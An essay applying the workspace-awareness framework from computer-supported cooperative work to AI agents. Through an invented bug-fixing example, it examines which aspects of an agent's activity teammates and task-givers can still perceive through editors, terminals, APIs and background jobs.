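# Workspace awareness applied to AI agents: what a team can still see of who did what, where, when and how

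## The elements of workspace awareness and how people gather them

Workspace awareness is people's moment-to-moment knowledge of who else is in a shared workspace, what they are doing, where, and why. The term comes from computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies how groups work together through computers. The computer scientists Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg developed the concept in the 1990s for small groups of people around a shared surface, such as a whiteboard or a drawing on linked screens. They divided it into elements, each of which answers a question.

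Agents now do some of the work in shared workspaces. An agent is a software system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands and sending requests to other programs. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes long workflows in which people and agents take part at different times. In its example of a scientific team, one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data collection, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. The person who started the agent's task, the task-giver, usually sees its session. The other people on the team, the teammates, usually do not, and the statistician may see only the finished code. When an agent does the work, which elements of workspace awareness can a human team still perceive, which does a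 system record but show to nobody, and which need a new display, meaning an interface that shows people an element without making them search a log?

### Definition, roots and limits

The concept of workspace awareness appears in a September 1995 technical report on groupware (software that people use to work together), *Workspace Awareness in Real-Time Distributed Groupware*. *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001; journal version 2002) gave the concept the form that later researchers use. It defines workspace awareness as an "up-to-the-moment understanding" of how someone else is interacting with the group's shared workspace. Papers on agents still cite the framework, including *DocuTeam* (2026), on agents that hold discussions around a changing document, and *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), on people and an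 agent working in one creative workspace at the same time.

Workspace awareness is awareness of people and what they do to the document, so knowing the document's state is not enough. It is also limited to the task. Knowing which colleagues are in the office and free for a chat is a different kind of awareness, with its own literature.

The concept builds on situation awareness, an idea from military aviation that Mica Endsley sums up as "knowing what is going on". Endsley distinguishes three levels. At level 1 a person perceives the relevant things in the environment, at level 2 understands what they mean for the task, and at level 3 predicts what they will do next. Gutwin and Greenberg treat workspace awareness as a special case of situation awareness in which the difficulty has a different source. A fighter pilot has more information than anyone could take in. Two people can easily sort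 slides together on a table, but when they do the same job through linked computers, they lose most of the information they would have had at the table. They then fail to perceive what they need, or the system presents it so poorly that they have trouble understanding it. The framework concentrates on these problems, which belong to levels 1 and 2.

Linked computers give people less information about each other's work than a real table does, for three reasons. Input and output devices carry only a fraction of the sights and sounds available at a table. Actions on a computer also produce less information in the first place. *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, an earlier version of the framework by Gutwin and Greenberg, illustrates this with removing an object: a person who picks it up and carries it away makes a long, visible movement, while a person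 who selects it and presses "delete" makes almost none. Finally, systems often don't show even the information they hold, because of what their designers decided to display.

Gutwin and Greenberg's framework is meant for groups of two to five people who work at the same time from different places, on a medium-sized flat surface with objects that everyone can see and move. The tasks are making and arranging things. Decision-making is outside the main focus because it involves less handling of objects, and larger groups are too, because few of them work over one surface at once. An agent that runs for an hour on a remote machine does not meet most of these conditions, which calls for caution in applying the elements to agents. Gutwin and Greenberg did, however, expect the basic structure to describe other kinds of awareness.

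Their evidence was modest, as they acknowledge. They drew on earlier research, their own trials of awareness displays, and informal observation. The observations covered three people who each did two puzzles and a block-building task with one of the researchers, nine pairs who laid out a newspaper spread, about six hours in a student newsroom, about four hours with three air traffic controllers in Calgary, and a few similar sessions. This is a reasonable basis for a vocabulary, but it cannot establish that the list of elements is complete or how much each one matters.

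### The elements

Ten elements concern the present. The categories, elements and questions in the tables below come from Gutwin and Greenberg. The last column adds an example in which Ana uses linked screens to follow what Ben is doing to a newspaper page.

| Category | Element | Questions | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Presence | Is anyone in the workspace? | Somebody else has the page open |
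| Who | Identity | Who is participating? Who is that? | It is Ben |
| Who | Authorship | Who is doing that? | Ben is the one moving the photo |
| What | Action | What are they doing? | He is shrinking the photo |
| What | Intention | What goal is that action part of? | He wants room for a longer headline |
| What | Artifact | What object are they working on? | The photo, and not its caption |
| Where | Location | Where are they working? | At the top of page two |
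| Where | Gaze | Where are they looking? | At the headline |
| Where | View | Where can they see? | His screen shows page two only |
| Where | Reach | Where can they reach? | He can change both pages |

View and reach are easy to confuse. View covers what a person can see, and reach covers what they can change. As the illustration suggests, a person can sometimes change things they can't see.

Six more entries concern the past.

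| Category | Element | Questions | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | Action history | How did that operation happen? | Ben cropped the photo, then shrank it |
| How | Artifact history | How did this artifact come to be in this state? | The article lost two paragraphs and gained a box |
| When | Event history | When did that event happen? | The cut came after lunch |
| Who (past) | Presence history | Who was here, and when? | Ben had the page open from two to three |
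| Where (past) | Location history | Where has a person been? | He has been on both pages |
| What (past) | Action history | What has a person been doing? | He has been cutting articles all afternoon |

Action history appears twice in the table, under "how" for the course of a single operation and under "what" for everything a person has been doing. "How" and "when" appear only among the entries for the past. Gutwin and Greenberg do not explain why, but a likely reason is that anyone watching an operation sees how and when it happens, so only someone who missed it needs to ask.

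They explain why there is no table for the future. People can work out the present and the past from what they perceive, but beliefs about the future take inference, extrapolation and prediction, which designers are unlikely to be able to support. The division between present and future is less clear than this suggests. Their own description of workspace awareness includes what others are going to do next, and in their list of display techniques the question beside intention changes to "What is she going to do?" Intention is therefore already partly about the future. Even when people work around a physical table, an observer has to infer intention from movements, or ask.

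### How people gather the elements

The answers come from three sources: other people's bodies, the objects in the workspace, and talk or gesture. A separate mechanism goes with each.

Consequential communication is the information that people pick up from seeing or hearing someone work, without that person meaning to inform them. Gutwin and Greenberg take the term from L. Segal, who studied teams of pilots and found that they spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. Segal concluded that they were watching the partner's interaction with the display, rather than just reading it. In an example from Donald Norman, an aircraft's captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing-gear lever, and the first officer notices the movement without paying attention to it, so both pilots know that somebody has lowered the gear.

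Feedthrough is the information other people get about an action by seeing the object it changed. When a person moves or edits something, the object's new state gives that person feedback, and anyone else who is watching can get the same feedback. In the Calgary control centre, the departures controller cannot follow everything the arrivals controller does, but can infer what the colleague has been doing when an aircraft's status changes from "approaching" to "landed" on the departures screen. People can use feedthrough and consequential communication together while the actor and the object are both in sight, but only feedthrough is left once distance or time separates the two.

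Feedthrough alone may not give people enough information for some tasks. The first version of Gutwin and Greenberg's radar view, a small second window with a miniature of the whole workspace, showed only objects moving, not who was moving them. By their analysis, this conveyed action and artifact, but for some layout tasks people needed more information about location, activity and identity. They then added outlines of what each person could see, miniature pointers and photographs, and users found the later versions more useful for some kinds of task.

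The third mechanism is intentional communication, in which people give information on purpose by speech, message or gesture. People state outright what they are doing less often than one might expect, and in the observed sessions they did so mainly when somebody asked or when the group was dividing up the work. People overhear much of the rest. Navigation teams on navy ships talk on an open circuit so that senior members can listen in on junior ones and juniors can learn from what they hear. People also keep up a running commentary addressed to nobody in particular, such as "I'm going to cut this article" in the newspaper task. Controllers on the London Underground did the same with curses and snatches of song, and their colleagues in the control room still learned something from them.

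Gutwin and Greenberg borrow a model from the psychologist Ulric Neisser in which knowledge directs where a person looks, and what the person sees corrects that knowledge. For example, a pilot who expects another aircraft notices faint signs of it sooner. On this account, someone who doesn't know that a colleague is at work has no reason to look.

### What people use awareness for, and how much they need

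Gutwin and Greenberg list five activities that workspace awareness helps with.

- Management of coupling. Coupling is how closely people are working together at a given moment. In a financial dealing room, dealers time a remark for the moment when a colleague finishes writing a ticket or swallows a mouthful of lunch.
- Simplification of communication. Somebody who knows that the other person can see the same object can say "that one", or "do you think it will fit?", and leave the description out.
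- Coordination of action. People who can see which object a colleague is using tend to keep off it, and software locks on objects then matter less.
- Anticipation. Calgary controllers know that a regional controller will hand over each incoming flight, so they often put the cursor on the aircraft before the handover signal appears.
- Assistance. In a construction puzzle one participant reached over and placed a triangular piece for her partner, unasked, because she knew which pieces her partner still lacked.

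These uses limit how much anyone needs to display. Two factors determine how a designer should treat each element: how closely the participants interact and how often the element changes, which is called dynamism. Closer interaction requires more specific information, and more frequent changes require more frequent updates to the display. If everyone keeps to an assigned part of the workspace, displaying location is pointless. *Workspace Awareness for Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 1996), an earlier short paper, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where people may need to know which region the others are working on but not which piece each of them holds.

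### Reports and traces

People can learn about an agent's work from messages it writes or from its changes in the document itself. Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, compared these two sources of information for groups of human writers, a decade before the journal version of the framework.

They divide the explicit route into informational and role-restrictive mechanisms. Informational mechanisms let people tell each other what they have done, for instance through the note a version-control system prompts for with each change, or through mail built into a writing tool. Role-restrictive mechanisms give each person a role and limit what that role can do. If a colleague is a "reviewer" who can read and annotate but not edit, the others know roughly what kind of activity to expect, but the role doesn't show them its content.

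Dourish and Bellotti raise three objections to having people supply awareness information explicitly. The person who supplies it must put in effort or give up some freedom, while the benefit goes to the group. The sender also decides what is relevant, although relevance depends on what the recipients are doing, which the sender may not know. Finally, recipients get the information when the sender sends it and cannot browse it when they need it.

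They propose shared feedback instead, where the system automatically collects information about each person's operations and presents it as background in the same space as the work, so others can look at it or ignore it. Shared feedback overlaps with two of Gutwin and Greenberg's mechanisms, consequential communication and feedthrough, whereas a written change note is intentional communication.

Dourish and Bellotti's evidence is a study of ShrEdit, a text editor in which several people can type in one document at once. They analysed video of four groups of three designers, who worked in separate places with audio or video links between them. Each group had 90 minutes to plan an unstaffed post office that would be open around the clock. The designers had no assigned roles and no structured reports, and they moved freely between working alone, discussing and editing a single item together.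 They complained that ShrEdit did not show other people's cursors. They rarely used the commands for finding or following a colleague because the controls were clumsy. Instead they asked each other where they were, and one designer answered that he was "down in the fax stuff".

So the study supports the claim that groups can coordinate without formal roles and reports. It gives weaker support to the idea that shared feedback is enough, because talk dominated the sessions and there was no comparison group without an audio link. The objection that written accounts take effort to produce is much weaker for agents, which can write them easily. The other two objections still apply, because the sender selects what the account contains and decides when it arrives.

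Dourish and Bellotti thought shared feedback could also be used by people who are not online at the same time. Their simple example is the change bar, a mark in the margin beside altered text. A more detailed mark could show who made the change and what kind of change it was. Such marks would leave a lasting record of activity in the workspace, next to the work.

### Returning to changed work

The 2001 framework covers only briefly the situation of a teammate who opens a project in the morning and finds that an agent altered it overnight. Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, start from Gutwin's entries for the past and extend them to someone who has been away for hours, days or weeks. They call this change awareness, the ability to track changes that others made to a document or workspace in the meantime.

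In one of their cases, developers in the Canadian town of Canmore exchanged successive versions of a subdivision plan with the town's administrative office. In one version they added a gate across the main entrance road. The office approved the plan, and the oversight came to light only after the developers had built the gate. The story made the front page of the local paper. The gate was a small mark on a complex drawing with many other changes. The developers said they had also told a staff member about it. If so, the information was available through both feedthrough and intentional communication, and the key staff still missed it.

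According to Tam and Greenberg, a returning person first asks whether anything has changed, and a system should let them find out with almost no effort. Further questions fall under the familiar five headings (who, what, where, when and how) plus "why". Under "where", Tam and Greenberg add gaze history (where a person has looked) and edit history (where a person has made changes). Under "who", they add identity, authorship history and readership history. Readership history shows who has seen an item, which matters because a colleague who has read a change without objecting may have tacitly accepted it.

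Tam and Greenberg also split "how" in two. Process history gives the steps that brought the work to its present state, and outcome history gives only the difference between before and after. A graphic artist who wants to learn a technique needs the steps, while a newspaper editor checking an article has time only for the result. They divided "why" into cognitive history, the reasoning or plan behind a change, and motivational history, the impulse that prompted it. They doubted that computers could reconstruct either one and expected most of this information to come from notes that people attach to their own changes.

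People ask the same question in different ways depending on where they start. Someone concerned with a particular object asks what happened to it, someone following a colleague asks what that colleague did, and someone responsible for an area asks what happened there. Tam and Greenberg used this scheme to criticise PastDraw, a drawing program they had built that showed changes through colour, text labels and animated replay. They judged that it fully tracked two of the framework's thirteen kinds of history, edit history and event history. It also mostly showed changes to individual objects, which made it hard to see the larger change that a set of small edits belonged to. This is the designers' own analysis and not a user test, but it suggests that a tool can mark many changes and still leave most of the questions unanswered.

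### Five channels through which agents act

An agent's channel, the route by which it acts, affects which of these traces it leaves for others to pick up. Surveys of the technology usually sort agents by interface. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), for example, distinguishes agents that use graphical interfaces from those that use a terminal and those that combine environments. Five channels are worth separating for a team's awareness.

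A shared editor is a document or canvas that several participants can change at the same time. An agent uses one when it rewrites a paragraph while two colleagues are typing further down the page. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* is about this kind of simultaneous work.

A graphical interface is the set of windows, buttons and menus that people use to operate software. The agent reads the screen or the structure of the page, then clicks and types, for example to fill in an expense form on a company website.

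A terminal is a channel for sending text commands to a computer and receiving text back. *Terminal Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from the shell, the program that interprets the commands, and from command-line tools, the programs that a user starts through the shell. An agent might use a terminal to rename four hundred photographs by date with one command, without a terminal window being open. The system in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can work through both a graphical interface and a terminal. It sends clicks to the screen as ordinary input events but runs commands directly in a shell, without opening a terminal application. The shell's history still records the commands, and the verifiers that assess the task can find them there.

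An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. An agent uses an API when it adds a meeting to the team calendar by sending a request to the calendar service, and no one needs to have the calendar open. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes API tools for listing records, creating entries and updating fields, and compares agents that use them with agents that click through web pages and agents that work from a terminal. These terminal agents call the same kind of API, so one action can belong to both the terminal and API channels.

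A background job is work that runs with nobody watching it, often on another machine or at a set hour. For example, an agent might go through the day's customer complaints overnight and leave a summary for the morning. A job can run in the background whether the agent uses a terminal, an API or a graphical interface. Lindley and colleagues note that awareness is easiest to maintain in conversation and harder in asynchronous work, where both sharing information and taking it in require effort.

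## Theory: what each element becomes when the actor has no body

Take an invented example. Mira and Tom belong to a team of four that runs an online shop, and at 18:00 Mira gives an agent a bug to fix: some customers pay twice when their connection drops. The agent works for two hours on a rented machine, in a private copy of the code and under Mira's account. It takes 60 actions:

- 38 file reads
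- 9 shell commands: two searches, five test runs, the installation of a testing tool, and one command that uploads the finished changes to the team's repository (its shared store of code)
- 6 API calls: two that fetch the bug report, two that look up old payments in the payment company's test system, one that creates a test payment there, and one that opens a pull request
- 7 edits to 4 files, including one edit that cancels an earlier one

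A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, with a page where colleagues can compare the old and new versions. By 20:00 the agent has created this page, with a five-line message at the top.

At 19:00 Tom is still working on one of the same four files. He can't answer any of the framework's questions about the agent, because its edits are in a copy he can't access. The test payment is already visible outside that copy, but nobody on the team has the test system open. Mira could watch the session on her phone. By 9:00 the next morning the session is over and the rented machine is gone. Mira can open the session log, and Tom has the pull request and the message. The table gives the best answer each of them could find.

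| Element | Mira at 19:00 | Mira at 9:00 | Tom at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The session is running | The session has ended | Unknown |
| Identity | The session, the model and herself as task-giver | The same | Mira's account |
| Authorship | The agent takes every action in the session | The same | He can't tell the agent's edits from Mira's |
| Action | A test run, the third so far | None under way | None that he can see |
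| Intention | Step three of a written plan | The whole plan | The purpose stated in the message |
| Artifact | The payment code | The four changed files and every file the agent read | The four changed files |
| Location | A folder on the rented machine | Nowhere now | Only where the changed files belong |
| Gaze | The test results it has just received | Nothing now, but the log lists the reads | Unknown |
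| View | An estimate from the session text | An estimate from the log | Unknown |
| Reach | Whatever her own account can change | The same | He knows what Mira can change, but not that an agent could |
| Action history (how) | Each step so far | Each step | Only the result |
| Artifact history | Each edit so far | All seven edits | One comparison of before and after |
| Event history | The time of each action so far | The time of all 60 actions | The times of the upload and the pull request |
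| Presence history | There since 18:00 | There from 18:00 to 20:00 | Somebody was there around 20:00 |
| Location history | Folders and services so far | All folders and services | Only where the changed files belong |
| Action history (what) | Everything so far | Everything | What the message mentions |

Mira and Tom could find these answers, but they don't necessarily know them. If Mira went to dinner at 18:05 and read only the five lines in the morning, she knows about as much as Tom, plus the fact that an agent did the work.

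### Who: one name becomes four

When a person changes a shared document, colleagues can tell from one name who made the change, whom to ask about it and whose permissions allowed it. When an agent makes the change, they have to learn each of these separately.

- The model is the language model that chose the actions. Its name is useful to someone who knows that model's typical mistakes.
- The session is the particular run. Anyone who wants to read the log has to know which session to open.
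- The account determines what the agent could change and whose name appears in the records.
- The task-giver is the person to ask.

Tom sees only the account and concludes that Mira wrote the fix. She is the right person to ask, but he may ask her "Why did you remove this check?", which assumes that she remembers removing it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an acting system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and credentials. E is the environment the system acts in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Zhu and Cai argue that results should be attributed to the whole combination, because the same model can achieve different things with a different harness. If Tom knew only the model's name, he would therefore know only part of what had worked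 on the code. They also distinguish U from the people the system affects, who may bear the consequences without having delegated anything and who need their own ways to receive notice and to object. Tom is one of these people if the agent has rewritten the function he was editing.

Authorship, the link between an action and whoever carried it out, depends on how a system assigns identity. Gutwin and Greenberg list techniques such as colouring each passage by its creator, or drawing a line from an object to a name in the list of participants. If colours are assigned by account and the agent works through Mira's, their edits look the same. An attribution marker in the repository would let Tom tell them apart.

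Presence is also less clear-cut for agents. A colleague who has gone home has stopped editing, but Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that can persist after an interaction with an agent, including the task, which can pause and resume, and authority, in the form of credentials that remain valid. A scheduled agent may be absent at 21:00 and back at 2:00 without anyone doing anything in between. A team therefore needs to know what could start up again, as well as whether anyone is in the workspace now.

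### What: a written plan in place of a movement

At a table, actions take long enough for other people to see them happen, but many of an agent's actions take a fraction of a second. Gutwin and Greenberg faced this problem with menu commands and suggested using an indicator to make a hard-to-see action visible and an animation to lengthen an instantaneous one. Both could work for an agent's edits in a shared editor. Neither helps Tom at 19:00 unless the system also sends information about the private copy to his screen.

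The artifact, the object someone is working on, needs a narrower definition for an agent. A person at a table usually handles the object they are working on. The agent read many files and changed four, and either group could count as what it was working on. Without the log, a teammate can identify only the changed files.

Intention changes the most. When people work side by side, observers infer a goal from movements. An agent's individual steps reveal little about its goal, since reading a file could serve almost any purpose. But many agents write a plan before they act, and intention can then mean that plan, which a person can read directly. In the example, the plan has five steps: reproduce the double payment, find the code that retries payments, add a check, run the tests, and open the pull request.

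The plan also covers part of the future, which Gutwin and Greenberg left out of their tables. At 19:00 Mira can read that the agent still has to finish the check, run the tests and open a pull request. The agent may not keep to the plan, and only its later actions will show whether it does, but a system can store and display a written forecast. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes the future in its model of situation awareness for mixed teams. Each human and AI member has Endsley's three levels, and the third, prediction, includes anticipating what other members will do. Human members can base that prediction on the agent's plan.

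A plan can also let a user change what an agent will do before it starts. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to check email addresses and password strength in a web form and then update the tests. Before the agent begins, the user edits the plan to drop the password check and add a rule that usernames must be unique. For teammates, the closest technique in Gutwin and Greenberg's list is marking artifacts, where a person visibly marks the objects they intend to work on. With a mark on the payment file at 18:30, Tom would have learned of the overlap while he could still do something about it.

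### Where: reading, context and permissions

On a shared page, location is a point in a common space. Over two hours, the agent worked in a folder on a rented machine and sent requests to the payment company's test system. Tom had the same file open in another copy of the code. To avoid a clash, he needs to know which file in the shared code the agent is changing, but not which copy it is working in or the machine's address.

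Gaze becomes what the agent reads. File reads make up 38 of the 60 actions, but reading a file leaves it unchanged, so there is no feedthrough and the pull request doesn't show what the agent read. Suppose the refunds page depends on the function that the agent changed, but the agent never opened the refunds code. If Tom knew that, he would check refunds first. A pull request doesn't show what a human author looked at either, but Tom can ask Mira whether she thought about refunds, and he may know from working with her that she usually does.

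View, or what someone can see, becomes the contents of the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account when it chooses its next action. A file that the agent read at 18:05 may no longer be in the window at 19:30. *Terminal Agents* describes the harness as managing this window and determining what stays available from one turn to the next. Some systems also compress command output before returning it to the model, so Mira's screen might show a full test report when the model received a shortened one. Even a complete session log may list only what entered the window. The harness would need to store each request to the model to show what was still there at a given step.

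So Mira can watch the session and still misjudge the agent's view, which makes short expressions such as "that one" risky. If she types "use the other approach" at 19:00, the passage describing that approach may no longer be in the window. Gutwin and Greenberg's usual display for view, a rectangle around the part of the workspace on someone's screen, has no obvious equivalent here, because the window may hold pieces of thirty files, some command output and a summary of earlier steps.

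Reach becomes the agent's credentials and permissions. A person's reach can exceed their view, and with agents the gap can be far larger. Suppose the agent uses Mira's account, which can change thirty repositories and approve releases of the shop. The agent works on only four files, but for two hours it could use all the rest of that access. The pull request doesn't show this, because unused permissions leave no changes.

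Terminal access widens the gap further. *Terminal Agents* describes commands that modify files, install packages, use credentials and affect outside systems, and treats control of permissions and side effects as part of an agent's competence. A human colleague may have equally broad permissions, but other people have some idea of what that colleague would ordinarily do with them. They may have no such expectations about an agent session they have never seen.

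### The past improves while the present gets worse

For the entries about the past, Mira is better off with an agent than with a human colleague. A session log can list everything the agent opened between 18:00 and 20:00, in order and with times, which few people could do for their own work. In Tam and Greenberg's terms, Mira has the process history (the steps) and Tom has the outcome history (the result).

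Tom's outcome history is incomplete because two of the seven edits cancel out, so the comparison shows the effect of only the other five. He can't see that the agent tried an approach and abandoned it, and knowing that might save him from trying the same approach next week. If he only wants to know whether the new code is acceptable, he doesn't need to know about the abandoned attempt.

Mira can in principle answer the framework's questions about the past, but she has to search the log for each answer. Its sixty entries, some with pages of test output, take a while to read, and the log lists events in the order they occurred, not by importance. To find out why the agent removed a check, she has to locate the right step and read around it.

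### What happens to the three mechanisms

Consequential communication fails first, because an agent has no body to watch or hear. Tom can't see it frown at a failed test or go back to the same file for the fourth time. Mira has a partial substitute in the live session, where each file read appears on her screen as a by-product of the work, so she can notice that the agent keeps returning to one file. Gutwin and Greenberg's general remedy for missing bodies is embodiment, a visible stand-in for each person, such as a pointer, an avatar or a video image. An agent could have a pointer in a shared editor, but when it works in a private copy of the code, there is nowhere on Tom's screen for the pointer to appear.

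Some feedthrough remains. Seven of the 60 actions contribute to what Tom sees in the morning: the five edits that remain, the upload, and the API call that opened the pull request. Of the other 53, one left a test payment, and the rest changed nothing that a colleague might come across. The feedthrough is also late. People working around a table see an object change as it happens, but the agent's edits reached the shared repository only at the end, so Tom could not have learned of a change made at 18:40 until about 20:00.

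Tom has to learn the rest through intentional communication, which here is a five-line message about two hours of work. The message is his only source for the purpose of the change, the tests the agent ran, and anything it tried and dropped. Dourish and Bellotti's objection that the sender decides what is relevant applies fully here, because the agent didn't know that Tom was working on the same file. Whether the message is accurate is a separate question.

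Some of this communication could come earlier. Gutwin and Greenberg describe manifesting actions, which take the place of speech. For example, a shopper can ask to buy groceries by putting them on the counter, as long as the gesture is conspicuous enough for the clerk to recognise. An agent could open a draft pull request at 18:30 that lists the files it expects to change but contains no changes yet. Tom would then learn that work on those files had begun.

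The next table applies the same reasoning to the five channels. It rates what an ordinary set-up of each channel leaves for a teammate to see without the agent's session log. The ratings are judgements based on how the channels work, and particular products differ. "Perceivable" means a teammate can notice the element in a document, application or calendar that is already open. "Recorded only" means some system stores it, but a teammate would have to go and look. "Not recorded" means the channel itself stores nothing. Identity here means the account. For background jobs, the ratings cover what the scheduler (the program that starts the jobs) stores. Commands or calls inside a job also leave the traces of their own channels.

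| Element | Shared editor | Graphical interface | Terminal | API | Background job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Perceivable | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only |
| Identity | Perceivable | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only |
| Authorship | Perceivable | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not recorded |
| Action | Perceivable | Not recorded | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not recorded |
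| Intention | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Artifact | Perceivable | Perceivable | Recorded only | Perceivable | Not recorded |
| Location | Perceivable | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only |
| Gaze | Not recorded | Not recorded | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not recorded |
| View | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
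| Reach | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only |
| Action history | Recorded only | Not recorded | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not recorded |
| Artifact history | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not recorded |
| Event history | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only |
| Presence history | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only |
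| Location history | Not recorded | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only |

The shared-editor column assumes that the editor gives the agent its own name and cursor. Action under the graphical interface is rated "not recorded" because a web application usually stores the form that an agent submitted but not the clicks that filled it in. The artifact is perceivable there, and through an API, because a colleague who has the same record or calendar open sees it change. In a terminal, the changed files may stay in a private copy, as they did with Mira's agent. The terminal's rating for gaze covers only files that the agent reads with a shell command, because files read with a harness's own tool don't appear in the shell's history.

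Outside the shared editor, teammates perceive only the artifact. Most of the other elements are somewhere in a system's records. A session log would add more, including the agent's intention if it wrote a plan, but only for people who can open the log. Most elements are therefore already recorded and only need to be displayed. The main exception is view, which a system would first have to start storing.

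### A terminal is legible to the person in the session

Terminals and APIs get almost the same ratings in the table, but De Masi argues that terminals are a much better medium than APIs for people who work with agents. De Masi observes that many widely used coding agents work through a sequence of text, even inside a graphical editor. The agent must be able to operate its interface, and a human must be able to observe and direct the work. Text suits a language model because the commands it writes run directly, so it has no screen to interpret. Text also suits the human, who can talk with the agent, read its explanations, review what happened in order and approve the next step in a single stream.

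De Masi illustrates this with a login bug. The user asks for a fix, and the agent reports which file it is reading and which line lacks a check. It then shows the two new lines of code and asks permission to apply them. The user types "y", and the results of fourteen tests appear below. A raw API also works in text, but De Masi calls it opaque to human oversight because the requests pass between programs and nobody reads them.

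Zhu and Cai seem to contradict De Masi when they call APIs the most legible action interface available to an agent. A typed call (one with a fixed format) names an operation and its arguments, and the receiving service can authenticate the caller, check the format and record the request. The two positions are compatible because Zhu and Cai are concerned with the agent and the systems that check its requests, while De Masi is concerned with a person who follows the work as it happens.

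That person is the task-giver. Only Mira could read the nine shell commands in the example, and only if she watched. A program helps her by printing each step on her screen as readable text, and it could print the six API calls in the same way. De Masi accepts much of this, writing that the terminal has these properties by default and that designers can build them into other interfaces.

The reader also needs some expertise. De Masi argues that natural language removes the need to remember commands. This makes it easier to give instructions, but a person still has to understand the output. The shop's marketing manager could ask for the double payments to stop, but would then have to understand a comparison of two versions of a payment function. De Masi similarly argues that complex applications are difficult to oversee when users don't fully understand them, even if the information is presented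 clearly.

De Masi's argument is theoretical and draws mainly on software development, and no controlled test supports it. Some of the supporting figures measure the agents' success rather than people's understanding. For example, a text interface designed for agents beat the ordinary Linux shell by 10.7 percentage points on SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks. De Masi proposes an experiment in which people oversee the same task through either a readable text stream or an opaque replay of a graphical interface. It would measure the outcome, how accurately people intervene and how well their trust matches the agent's performance. This would be a good test of the claim about overseers, but teammates would need a separate condition in which they see neither the stream nor the replay.

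### Few people, real time and bodies

The framework assumes small groups, work in real time and bodies that others can watch, so one could fairly object that applying it to agents stretches it too far. The mapping above supports this objection for the mechanisms, since one of them disappears for teammates and another delivers its information late. The elements hold up better because they are questions. "What object are they working on?" still has an answer when the worker is a program on a rented machine, and Tom can still use that answer.

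Real time is the easiest of the three assumptions to relax, because Tam and Greenberg have already extended the entries about the past to people who return after an absence. The assumption about numbers is harder to relax. If each member of a four-person team runs five agents, there are 24 actors, too many for anyone to follow. For large spaces, Gutwin and Greenberg point to the focus/nimbus model as a complement to their own framework. In that model, people are less aware of others the farther away they are. To use it for code, a designer would have to define distance, which could, for example, depend on whether two pieces of code depend on each other.

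The objection is also practical, since many blanks in Tom's column may do no harm. Gutwin and Greenberg's rule is that closer interaction requires more specific information. Tom needed to know at 19:00 that somebody was changing his file, but not that the third test run had started. His other two teammates were working on the search page and could wait for the pull request. Showing all four people a live feed of 60 actions would fill in most of the table but would probably annoy three of them.

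### Schmidt's criticism: awareness as something people do

Schmidt (2002), in *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, objects that researchers use the word for very different things and often don't specify what the awareness is of. He wants them to study how awareness comes about, in particular how displaying work and monitoring it become "subtly attuned" to each other. On this view, awareness is a set of practices, and a list of elements of information misses what matters.

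*The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW* (Schmidt, 1998) describes the displaying half of these practices. Competent workers judge, in each situation, which parts of their work concern their colleagues. They let colleagues see those parts and keep the rest inconspicuous, partly to avoid complicating their colleagues' work. *Configuring Awareness* (Heath, Svensson and colleagues, 2002) likewise describes people who arrange their activities so that others unobtrusively notice things they might otherwise have missed.

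The criticism is serious in this example. A colleague who saw Tom working on the payment file might have said something or made the edit more noticeably. The agent had no information about Tom, so it had no reason to do either. Its log gives a trivial file read the same prominence as the edit that mattered to him. According to *The Awareness Network*, studies of displaying and monitoring have also overlooked how people work out who should see their actions and whose actions they should monitor. In Mira's session, the software settled this in advance by showing everything to the person who started the task.

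Part of the reply comes from Schmidt's own later work. Schmidt and Randall (2016), in *Preface to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering "Awareness" in CSCW'*, describe awareness as the skilful ways in which workers orient themselves to what is going on around them. They explain that people who handle paper, tools and stacks of files depend for this skill on accidental features of the setting that make each other's activity easy to observe, and that these features disappear when the work moves onto screens. The elements help identify which features have gone. At 19:00 Tom had nothing to monitor, however good he may be at monitoring his colleagues.

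*Supporting Effortless Coordination*, a survey of 25 years of research, traces the field to both ethnographic and technological roots, so the two approaches have separate histories. But they are not complete opposites, since Gutwin and Greenberg describe a cycle of perceiving and acting as well as a body of knowledge. They also warn that their displays only make information available, and that designers must still check whether people interpret it correctly and act appropriately.

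Schmidt's criticism limits what the tables can establish, because "perceivable" means only that a teammate could notice something, not that anyone will. A new display could change every "recorded only" entry to "perceivable" and still leave Tom no better informed, if the one fact he needs is among fifty he doesn't need. People may have to do some of the displaying themselves. Mira knew that Tom was working on payments, and a one-line message from her at 18:00 would have helped him more than the complete log.

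### Words borrowed from people

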